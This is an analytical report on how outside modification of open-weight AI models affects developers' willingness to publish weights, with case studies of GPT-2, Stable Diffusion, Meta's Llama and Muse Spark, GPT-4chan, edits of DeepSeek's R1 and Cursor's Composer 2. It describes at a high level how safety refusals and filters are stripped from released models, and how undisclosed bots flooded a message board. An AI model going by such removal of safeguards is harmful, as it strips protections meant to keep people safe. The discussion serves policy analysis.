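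The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules used to judge license compatibility. It falls to 3.2% under rules from the European Commission and to 1.1% under those from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues fairly argue that these older rules miss the conditions in machine-learning licenses. However, an application's license normally covers its own code, and the researchers identified applications by looking for code that loads a model by name. A program that fetches Llama from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be redistributing Llama. The higher figure is best read as a measure of how seldom applications carry over the model's terms, and a court might find far fewer breaches.

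Even permissive licenses usually require anyone redistributing the work to keep the license text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that only 3.2% of 4,077 models with a permissive label included both. The share was 1.5% for models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Among models that did include both, only 5.75% of their links to applications preserved the copyright notice. A developer that cared a great deal about credit from modifiers would presumably include its own copyright notice, so lost attribution may not matter enough to most developers to affect their releases.

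### Modification and later openness

None of these studies tests whether developers become less open after people modify their models. Habibi's regressions don't measure modification, and the counts of derivatives stop before the developer's next release decision.

The best-known cases show no clear pattern between how much a developer's models are modified and how restrictive its releases become. Alibaba has the most heavily modified models, yet it has loosened some of its license terms. Meta's models have fewer derivatives, and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. MiniMax and Moonshot tightened their licenses, but neither is among the 20 organizations with the most derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, where the 20th has about 3,000. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of the two companies' models in 2025 as "actually quite limited".

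This may reflect how derivatives are counted more than anything about the two companies. Both were concerned about hosts, but a host that serves the original weights uploads nothing to Hugging Face, so it isn't counted as a derivative. Very large models also attract few hobbyists, because few people can afford to retrain them. A proper test would have to measure resale separately, for instance by counting the companies that sell access to each model and estimating how much they sell.

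One way to run the test would be to follow each developer from one generation of models to the next:

$$\text{Open}_{i,g+1} = \alpha_i + \beta M_{i,g} + \gamma L_{i,g+1} + \delta D_{i,g} + \varepsilon_{i,g+1}$$

The outcome is how openly developer i releases generation g + 1, based on whether it publishes the weights, how restrictive the license is and how long users wait for them. M is the amount of modification of the previous generation, with separate measures for resale, stripping and value edits. L is the new model's lead over the best open alternative, as in Habibi's work, and D is the previous model's popularity. αᵢ accounts for some developers always being more open than others, and ε covers everything else. If β is negative, developers whose models attracted more modification than usual became less open afterward.

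Researchers would need to compare similar models, such as each generation's flagship, because a company can publish many small models while keeping its best one closed. They could count modifications made in the first three months after release. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a three-month count would capture most of the activity and still end before many developers' next major release.

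Popularity is the main obstacle to measuring how modification affects developers' release decisions. Suppose that half of all popular model families later close and only a tenth of obscure ones do, purely because popular models are easier to sell. People also modify popular models more. A simple comparison would then show heavily modified families closing about five times as often as the others, even if derivatives had no effect on developers' decisions. The bias could also run the other way. Alibaba earns money from cloud computing, so popularity may give it a reason to keep releasing weights, and the many derivatives of its models would then make modification appear to encourage openness.

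Including downloads in the regression only partly helps. Modification creates downloads, since a compressed copy brings in users who could not run the original, so holding downloads constant would remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Commercial pressure also depends on factors that downloads reflect poorly, such as a company's cash reserves, its plans to sell shares and the computing capacity available to serve its customers.

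A better approach would be to find an event that increased modification without making the models more popular. The stripping tool released in November 2025 is a candidate. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs data, so developers of small models were presumably more exposed to the tool than developers of very large ones. Researchers could check whether developers of small models became less open after that date relative to developers of very large ones. They would have to assume that nothing else affected the two groups differently in the same months, which is doubtful in such a fast-moving market.

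Even a clean comparison might find no effect, because developers may have taken the removal of refusals into account long before the tool appeared. OpenAI assumed in 2025 that determined attackers could remove the refusals from gpt-oss, so it would have learned little from a fourfold increase in stripped models. The sample would also be small, since few companies train leading models and each has released only a few generations. Habibi's study of 86 models estimated the effect of being a large technology company with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the effect of modification were equally hard to measure, a study of that size could easily miss a 15-point fall in the chance of open release.

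## Release histories and the reasons developers gave

Histories of individual releases include details that statistics omit, such as what a developer said before anyone had modified its model and what else was happening at the company. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, a dispute over the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Meta's changes in release policy between 2023 and 2026 are well documented. In each case the developer had feared or seen misuse, but modification did not clearly lead any of them to stop publishing weights permanently.

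### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. The following February it announced GPT-2, a text generator with about 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth that size. It said people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. RedMonk also recalls concern about racist output. Most of these uses required no modification, because GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed and OpenAI hadn't trained it to refuse anything, so there were no safeguards for users to remove.

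OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it shared unreleased versions with outside researchers and watched for misuse. It saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no strong evidence that they had done so. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The version from May scored 6.07, the one from August 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to publish the full model.

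An outside team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported this finding in the announcement of the full model's release. It released the model despite the finding, probably in part because withholding it no longer achieved much. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month two Brown University researchers released their own model of the same size after spending about $50,000 on computing.

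OpenAI's staged release is good evidence that it anticipated misuse and used the delay to learn about it. Skeptics suspected at the time that OpenAI wanted publicity, and the claim that the model was too dangerous to release did attract press coverage, but a developer interested only in attention had no need to spend nine months sending models to outside teams. OpenAI had also said in February that it would discuss the policy again in six months, so it didn't invent the staged plan afterward to explain a change of mind.

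GPT-2 is weaker evidence of how a developer would decide with more money at stake, because OpenAI did not sell access to its models in 2019 and so lost no sales by publishing it. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, whose weights it never published. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and a paid service let it respond to misuse. It had already worried about misuse in 2019, but the chance to earn money was new. RedMonk likewise thinks that closed models became common partly because companies could sell something scarce.

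### Stable Diffusion and a partner that didn't wait

Stable Diffusion turns written descriptions into images. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power from Stability AI, which published the weights in August 2022. A filter in the accompanying software blocked images it classed as sexual, but the filter was separate from the model, and anyone could turn it off by editing the code. People quickly used the model to make pornography, including fake images of real people. In September the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged White House officials to address models released this way.

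Stability held back the next version, 1.5, but Runway published it on October 20. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability soon dropped the request. Daniel Jeffries, then Stability's chief information officer, wrote that the company had slowed down because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses.

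Even if this was Stability's real reason, its caution delayed the release by only a few weeks. Two companies had the weights, and the one more willing to publish decided for both, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Stability also had commercial reasons to want control of version 1.5. It had announced $101 million in new funding three days before the dispute, and its takedown request was about ownership, not safety.

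Version 2.0, which Stability released in November 2022, is better evidence of a response to misuse. The company used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data, which made the model much worse at producing them. This closely fits the explanation of its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who told users that an open model should not be able to depict both children and sexual content because people could combine the two. The change was also harder to undo than the earlier filter, because users had to fine-tune the model on new images instead of deleting a line of code.

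Many users complained that Stability had crippled the model. It was also worse at imitating particular artists, because Stability had replaced the component that interprets written prompts. Many users kept using and fine-tuning version 1.5. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1 with a much looser filter, explaining that the old one had removed too many ordinary pictures of people.

Stability therefore responded to misuse by changing what its model could do while continuing to publish weights. Its earlier releases limited how much it could restrict the model, because anyone who disliked the safer version could keep using the old one. A strict filter drove users away without preventing much harm. A developer that has already published a permissive model faces something like the release game with a rival, except that it is competing with its own previous version.

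### Meta stays open through a leak and military use

Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only in February 2023, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Within two more weeks, a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest version into an assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and the danger of misuse. The next month, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, modify and use commercially. Meta was therefore probably not alarmed by losing control of the first model's weights, and it may have learned from the leak how eagerly outsiders would build on its models.

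Zuckerberg explained the policy in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He argued that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it already depended on Apple's for its phone apps. He counted modification as a benefit, and The Next Web (2026) recounts that he expected outside developers to improve Llama and make smaller versions of it. In an April 2024 interview, however, he had said Meta would not publish a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

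On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorized, but it could not take the model back. Three days later, Meta announced an exception to the prohibition that allowed US government agencies and defense contractors to use Llama for national security work.

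Meta can't have arranged the new policy over a weekend, since it named Lockheed Martin and other contractors as partners and described projects already under way. The report from China may have affected when or how Meta announced the policy. After the most politically awkward known modification of Llama, Meta permitted more uses rather than restricting access, and it published the weights of two Llama 4 models the following April.

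Rivals' use of Llama may have mattered more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, along with smaller models it had made by training Llama and Qwen on R1's answers. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Meta assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Meta's AI infrastructure director reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next version of Llama. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* later described frustration inside Meta that Chinese laboratories had used Llama's open design to build competing tools.

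The most direct sign that derivative work made Meta less willing to publish is a secondhand account of what unnamed people felt. DeepSeek built R1 itself on its own base model and used Llama only for some of the smaller versions, so Meta would have faced a strong new competitor even if it had never released any weights.

### Explanations for the closed Muse Spark

The weights of Meta's main language models have had the following history:

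| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Two models published; the largest, Behemoth, never was |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published |

In a second letter, in July 2025, Zuckerberg signaled that Meta might change its approach to open release. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about "what we choose to open source", citing safety (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). The company was in the middle of an expensive reorganization. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained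 benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, and in June Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its cofounder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

Wang later gave safety as the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that early in its training the model had "triggered some high risk areas", especially in biology, as quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards included trained refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for dangerous users.

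Meta can monitor users only when the model runs on servers it controls, and anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals. Publishing the weights would therefore have undone the measures that made the launch acceptable to Meta. This is the best argument that Meta kept the weights closed because of modification, specifically the removal of safeguards, which it expected but had not yet seen. The decision also fits the limit Zuckerberg had set two years earlier.

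But the same report contains evidence against this explanation. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of what it called bottlenecks to building weapons. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, while one open model scored 56.3. The two tied at 92.0 on operational execution, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. On these tests, at least, people could already download a model that was about as capable in biology, the field Wang had emphasized. Meta therefore had a weaker reason to withhold the weights when judged by the risk a release would add than when judged by its own threshold for high risk.

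Meta also had commercial motives before the launch. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to make sure they posed no new level of safety risk and to keep some pieces proprietary, which would not help prevent a biological attack. The sources also said some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios noted that Alibaba had recently withheld its strongest Qwen models too, so the pressure to withhold models was probably not unique to Meta.

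Commentators often cite lagging model quality to explain both Meta's move to closed weights and its return to open ones, so it cannot by itself explain both. According to The Decoder, Meta's new model, then code-named Avocado, couldn't match Google's Gemini 3.0 in internal tests, and Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini temporarily. On Muse Spark's launch day, The Next Web argued that a company trying to catch up has reason to keep its technical innovations from rivals. When Meta returned to open weights that August, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the company might be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic.

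The expense of training and the need for revenue don't fully explain why several developers retreated from open release either. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* gives both as the reasons, and RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Meta can pay for models out of its advertising income, but by 2026 it also ran its own online service for developers, which weakened one of the main reasons Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024. Yet Meta still ran that service when it published Muse Spark's weights six months after launch.

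### Partway back

On August 10, 2026, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes it as Meta's first open model in more than a year and reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the proprietary Muse Spark models. Meta also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg criticized the idea that AI can be safe only under "an extreme concentration of power".

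Meta released the promised weights on October 15. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company wrote that it had given the 816-billion-parameter model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns. It reported strong safeguards and said that the model met the company's thresholds for release.

If biological risk kept Muse Spark closed in April, Meta didn't explain in its October announcement why publishing the weights had become acceptable. Modifiers can usually remove refusals cheaply, so more safety training shouldn't have made publication much safer. Meta also didn't mention testing the model by fine-tuning it maliciously, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Meta may have reduced the danger in some other way. It may also have applied different thresholds, since its April report and October announcement refer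 to safety frameworks with different names.

The competition had clearly changed. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* linked Meta's return to open models to pressure from Chinese ones. Meta claimed to have the most capable American open-weight model, which does not rule out a better Chinese one. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Wang described the newer Muse Spark 1.3 as ahead of any current Chinese model, and that Meta had not decided whether to publish it.

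This is close to what Habibi's theory predicts, though a company that cared only about marginal risk would behave much the same way. Meta also had a political reason to publish. Zuckerberg was asking Washington to remove obstacles to American open models, and that request is more persuasive from a company that releases them.

The October announcement shows that Meta doesn't object to modification itself. In it, Meta encourages developers to customize the model, points them to tools for doing so, and lists several companies that host it. The license's limited commercial terms suggest that Meta cares more about who profits from the model than about who edits it.

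### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 also started a public argument about open weights. US officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, and technology companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. RedMonk counted 235 companies among the signatories by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed, while Anthropic did not sign.

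The signatories treat modification as one of the main benefits of open weights. An organization can adapt a model to its own needs, run it wherever it likes and keep what it learns, without depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open ones, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

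RedMonk gives a better example than any in the letter. While defending itself against a cyberattack, Hugging Face tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM, an open model without those restrictions. A developer can't foresee every legitimate request its safeguards will block, and users who control the weights don't have to persuade the developer to make an exception during an emergency.

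Anthropic has never published the weights of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27. He denied that he had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little for safety because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they published them.

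Amodei thought that open weights could pose a higher risk of misuse because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. His strongest example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model favors the attackers, and adding more defenders doesn't remove the delay. A developer that discovered this danger after release could not withdraw the weights.

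Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that evidence would determine whether open weights add risk. He also mentioned modular training, the method AE Studio and Anthropic researchers developed for removing dangerous knowledge from the public version of a model.

Both sides accept that developers can't control modified versions, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from that. The answer probably varies by field. A company can sometimes fix its software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. So the signatories could be right about many cyberattacks, and Amodei could be right about pandemics.

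### How much a stated reason is worth

Neither document is good evidence of why a particular company publishes or withholds weights. Many of the signatories profit from other people's models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Together AI and Fireworks AI host them, and Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's R1. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a release. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their strongest models closed, and Meta signed before it had published any version of Muse Spark.

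Anthropic's position also suits its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Both the accusation and the denial are hard to verify, because a company would keep its weights private and talk about safety whether it was worried about misuse or protecting its sales.

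A developer's claim that it withheld its weights for safety is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose an observer thinks safety and commercial motives are equally likely. If a developer with safety motives would cite safety 95% of the time, and one with commercial motives would do so 80% of the time, hearing the safety explanation raises the probability of a safety motive from 50% to about 54%. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any explanation that almost any company would give.

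Statements that go against a company's interests are more informative. Examples are the signatories' admission about modified versions and Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have helped his company. But neither statement did much harm to the speaker's interests. The signatories went on immediately to argue against restrictions, and the tests Amodei prefers would probably be harder for open developers to pass, since they can't rely on monitoring users after release.

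A reason is also more credible if the developer commits to it before knowing which decision it will support. Zuckerberg came closest to this in April 2024, when he said Meta would not publish a model if releasing it became irresponsible. But he named no test or score, so Meta could withhold Muse Spark and publish a version of it months later without breaking its word.

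## Models whose values were edited by others

A developer's actions after someone changes its model's values are better evidence of how such edits affect its willingness to release weights than its general statements about openness. The best-documented edits were made to models from two developers. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a model from the research group EleutherAI to write like users of a notoriously hateful message board. In 2025 Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Neither EleutherAI nor DeepSeek appears to have become less willing to publish weights as a result.

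### GPT-4chan and the platform that blocked it

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the training data covered three and a half years and 134.5 million posts. GPT-J continued whatever text a user typed, so Kilcher had no refusals to remove. His edit gave the model the board's attitudes. He then had ten bots post its writing on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They made about 30,000 posts over two days, roughly a tenth of the board's traffic.

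Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But The Gradient (2022) reports that all three scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it more truthful. The evidence about its values is less formal. In the Hugging Face discussion *Decision to Post*, KCramer described objectionable output in three of four trials with harmless prompts.

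*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before uploading the model, but the site had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion that KCramer had started and called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought researchers could learn from the model. Hugging Face would keep it online if Kilcher warned clearly about its problems and visitors could not try it in their browsers. Critics replied that the greater danger came from people downloading it to produce abuse in bulk. The company hurriedly built a feature to limit access, then soon blocked downloads completely.

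Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan within days, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and at least one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face left GPT-J, the model GPT-4chan was built from, available. Neither Mellor nor Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports any action or comment from EleutherAI, which developed GPT-J.

EleutherAI had already explained why it accepted the risk of misuse. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), its paper on a larger model, appeared two months before Kilcher's video and argues that governments and companies able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual is. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* calls it "futile" to try to keep the technology from bad actors. The group's silence about GPT-4chan therefore probably doesn't reflect indifference.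 Its executive director, Stella Biderman, later warned a US Senate forum about the dangers of secrecy in AI research. EleutherAI moved away from training ever larger models in early 2023, but it explained this as a shift toward studying how models work and how to align them.

### Two edits of DeepSeek's R1

*R1dacted* (2025) documents that R1's political censorship is partly in its weights, so running the model outside China does not remove it. Perplexity released its edited version, R1 1776, on February 18, 2025, 29 days after DeepSeek released the original. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages, prepared factual answers in R1's step-by-step style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

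Perplexity tested R1 1776, its edited version of R1, on 1,000 questions, using people and AI models as judges. It found that the original R1 censored about 85% of sensitive questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%, and R1 1776 none. The edit lowered R1's score on a mathematics competition by about one percentage point and its scores on three other benchmarks by less. However, The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity didn't disclose where its replacement answers came from, so outsiders can't easily judge how balanced they were.

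The censorship also came back in some copies. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They wrote the start of the model's answers to get it to list subjects it avoided, then checked whether it refused questions about them. A copy compressed to 8-bit precision refused questions on ten groups of China-sensitive topics, while the uncompressed model refused none. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one in its paid service. It had fixed the problem by April 8.

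Microsoft released its own edit of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*, that month. According to the model card, Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported bias and 110,000 examples meant to make the model safer. In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 questions in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocked. R1 1776 answered the same share, but its answers were less relevant. MAI-DS-R1 also produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776 on 320 requests from a standard safety test. A modifier can evidently remove political refusals and strengthen other safeguards in the same edit. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a Chinese-language mathematics test, so Perplexity's edit harmed the model's abilities more than Perplexity's own benchmarks suggested.

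Counting how many questions a model answers can miss much of what a value edit is supposed to change. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on sensitive Chinese subjects and found slanted answers far more often than refusals. R1 refused only 2 of 16 questions but scored 3.54 for slant, compared with about 1 for answers on parallel Western subjects. Perplexity's judges looked for sanitized answers as well as refusals. Microsoft's second measure was relevance, and a one-sided answer can be relevant. Neither company reported checking whether its edit had introduced a slant against China.

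Researchers have since tried other methods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes removing the pattern in a model's weights that produces refusals, and separately training censored models to be honest about unrelated subjects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes edits that find and delete the parameters most associated with censorship. No company sells the results of these laboratory edits as a rival product, so they put less pressure on DeepSeek than Perplexity's edit did.

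DeepSeek had also changed another developer's model when it made the 70-billion-parameter R1 from Meta's Llama 3.3. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's version refused to discuss Chinese political subjects that Llama would discuss. Whether or not DeepSeek intended it, this changed the model's values in the opposite direction from Perplexity's edit. Meta still published the weights of Llama 4 less than three months after DeepSeek released its version of Llama 3.3.

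### DeepSeek's later releases

If DeepSeek had wanted to discourage such edits, it could have changed the terms of its next models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 under the MIT license |
| February 18, 2025 | Perplexity releases R1 1776 |
| March 24, 2025 | DeepSeek updates V3 and moves it from a custom license to MIT |
| April 2025 | Microsoft releases MAI-DS-R1 |
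| May 28, 2025 | DeepSeek releases an updated R1 under MIT |
| August 13, 2026 | DeepSeek publishes new V4-Pro weights under MIT |

The change to V3's license is the most informative of these events. DeepSeek's earlier custom license, preserved by ScanCode LicenseDB, required every derivative to carry at least the same use restrictions as the original. The MIT license has no such requirement, so DeepSeek gave up its main legal means of controlling derivatives five weeks after Perplexity's edit. It had already chosen MIT for R1, so it was probably extending an existing policy, but it evidently saw no reason to reverse that policy. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to license terms, found R1's license unchanged in May 2026.

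Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that V4-Pro kept its MIT license while several Chinese rivals tightened theirs. The new terms mainly covered hosting and revenue, so even the developers that wanted more control were not trying to stop others from editing their models' values.

DeepSeek's public silence is weaker evidence. The Decoder, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* and Rager and colleagues report no comment from the company about the edits, but they all appeared within a few months of R1 1776's release and could have missed a later comment. DeepSeek also says little in general. It made no formal announcement even when it updated V3 and changed the license, according to Awesome Capital's *DeepSeek updates V3 AI model, adopts new license* (2025).

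The license record is harder to dismiss, because any new restriction would appear in a public document. DeepSeek added none over almost 18 months and at least three further releases. This is fairly strong evidence that value edits didn't make DeepSeek less willing to publish weights, but much weaker evidence that the company didn't mind them. DeepSeek could not withdraw the permission it had given for R1, and a new license term against political edits would have been hard to enforce and would have drawn attention to the censorship. It may also have expected such edits when it chose the MIT license.

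### Reasons to tolerate an edit

Editing a model's values can make it usable in markets that the original can't serve. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Censorship can also interfere with answers to questions that are not mainly political. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek could hardly have sold an uncensored version itself, because China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values".

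But the MIT license did not require Perplexity to pay DeepSeek, so DeepSeek gained at most wider use and a better reputation. Demand for the edited versions was also uneven. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 lists about 57,000 downloads in one month, while OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows that no company has offered Microsoft's version on that marketplace since December 12, 2025. This reason fits DeepSeek's behavior, but the benefit was probably too small to explain why it publishes weights.

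A new name also helps protect the original developer. GPT-4chan's name alluded to OpenAI's GPT-3, which Kilcher hadn't used, and mentioned neither EleutherAI nor GPT-J. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, and other critics blamed Hugging Face for hosting it. One critic told Vice that GPT-3's guardrails would have prevented Kilcher from building such a bot with it, which came close to blaming EleutherAI for releasing a model without guardrails. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both kept "R1" in their names, but complaints still went to the modifier. A Hugging Face user accused Perplexity of adding biased content about China and reported R1 1776 as an ethical issue. Hugging Face had blocked GPT-4chan after a public outcry over hate speech, but it left R1 1776 online.

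### Reasons to resist one

A Chinese developer might fear trouble at home if foreigners use its model to criticize the government. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to Chinese rules from 2017 and 2020 that require content filtering and penalize companies that don't comply. DeepSeek has kept its models in line with official positions, and observers found the May 2025 update of R1 stricter than earlier versions. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures how often models comply with requests involving political claims, DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests critical of China. V4 Pro's rate was 55 points lower for the critical requests, while ten of the 19 models tested had drops of less than 10 points.

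Political pressure seems to affect how DeepSeek's models answer more than whether the company publishes them. If officials had held DeepSeek responsible for Perplexity's edit, the company probably would not have kept releasing weights on terms that let anyone make similar edits. Domestic rules alone would explain why the R1 update released three months after R1 1776 was stricter, though DeepSeek may also have wanted to show officials that its own version still complied.

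Blame from the wider public is harder to rule out as a deterrent. GPT-4chan is a mild test, because Kilcher's critics could not point to a specific person it had injured. He challenged them to name a harm that GPT-J or a list of swear words could not have caused. The Gradient answered that he had saved the next person the work of building a hate-speech model, a reasonable objection but not one that forces a developer to change its policy. An edited model that incited a killing might bring much more attention to the original's developer.

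A developer may also want its model's values to last for their own sake. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* argues that open models are a source of soft power because they tend to reflect their developers' values, and an edit like Perplexity's removes some of that influence. DeepSeek is a poor test of this motive because the law requires the values that Perplexity removed, and the company may not care about them. EleutherAI is also a poor test because it gave GPT-J no particular values to defend. There is no example here of a developer that chose its model's values out of conviction, released the weights and then saw a popular derivative reverse those values.

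Such a developer could still release its next model but try to make the values harder to notice and remove, for instance by training the model to give slanted answers instead of refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that Alibaba's newer Qwen models refuse less than older ones but slant their answers more. A modifier who only removes refusals would leave that slant in place. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to prefer slanted answers, since users notice a refusal immediately.

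## Models sold under another name

Perplexity and Microsoft kept "R1" in the names of their edited models, so users could tell that DeepSeek had made the original. Other modifiers leave the original name out. The best-documented example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and launched without mentioning Kimi.

### Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, launched its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, called the model "frontier-level" and credited its improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". It didn't say whose model Cursor had continued to train.

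A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the requested model's name, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Here "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly blocked it again, so the public learned about Kimi's role only because of a temporary lapse in that blocking.

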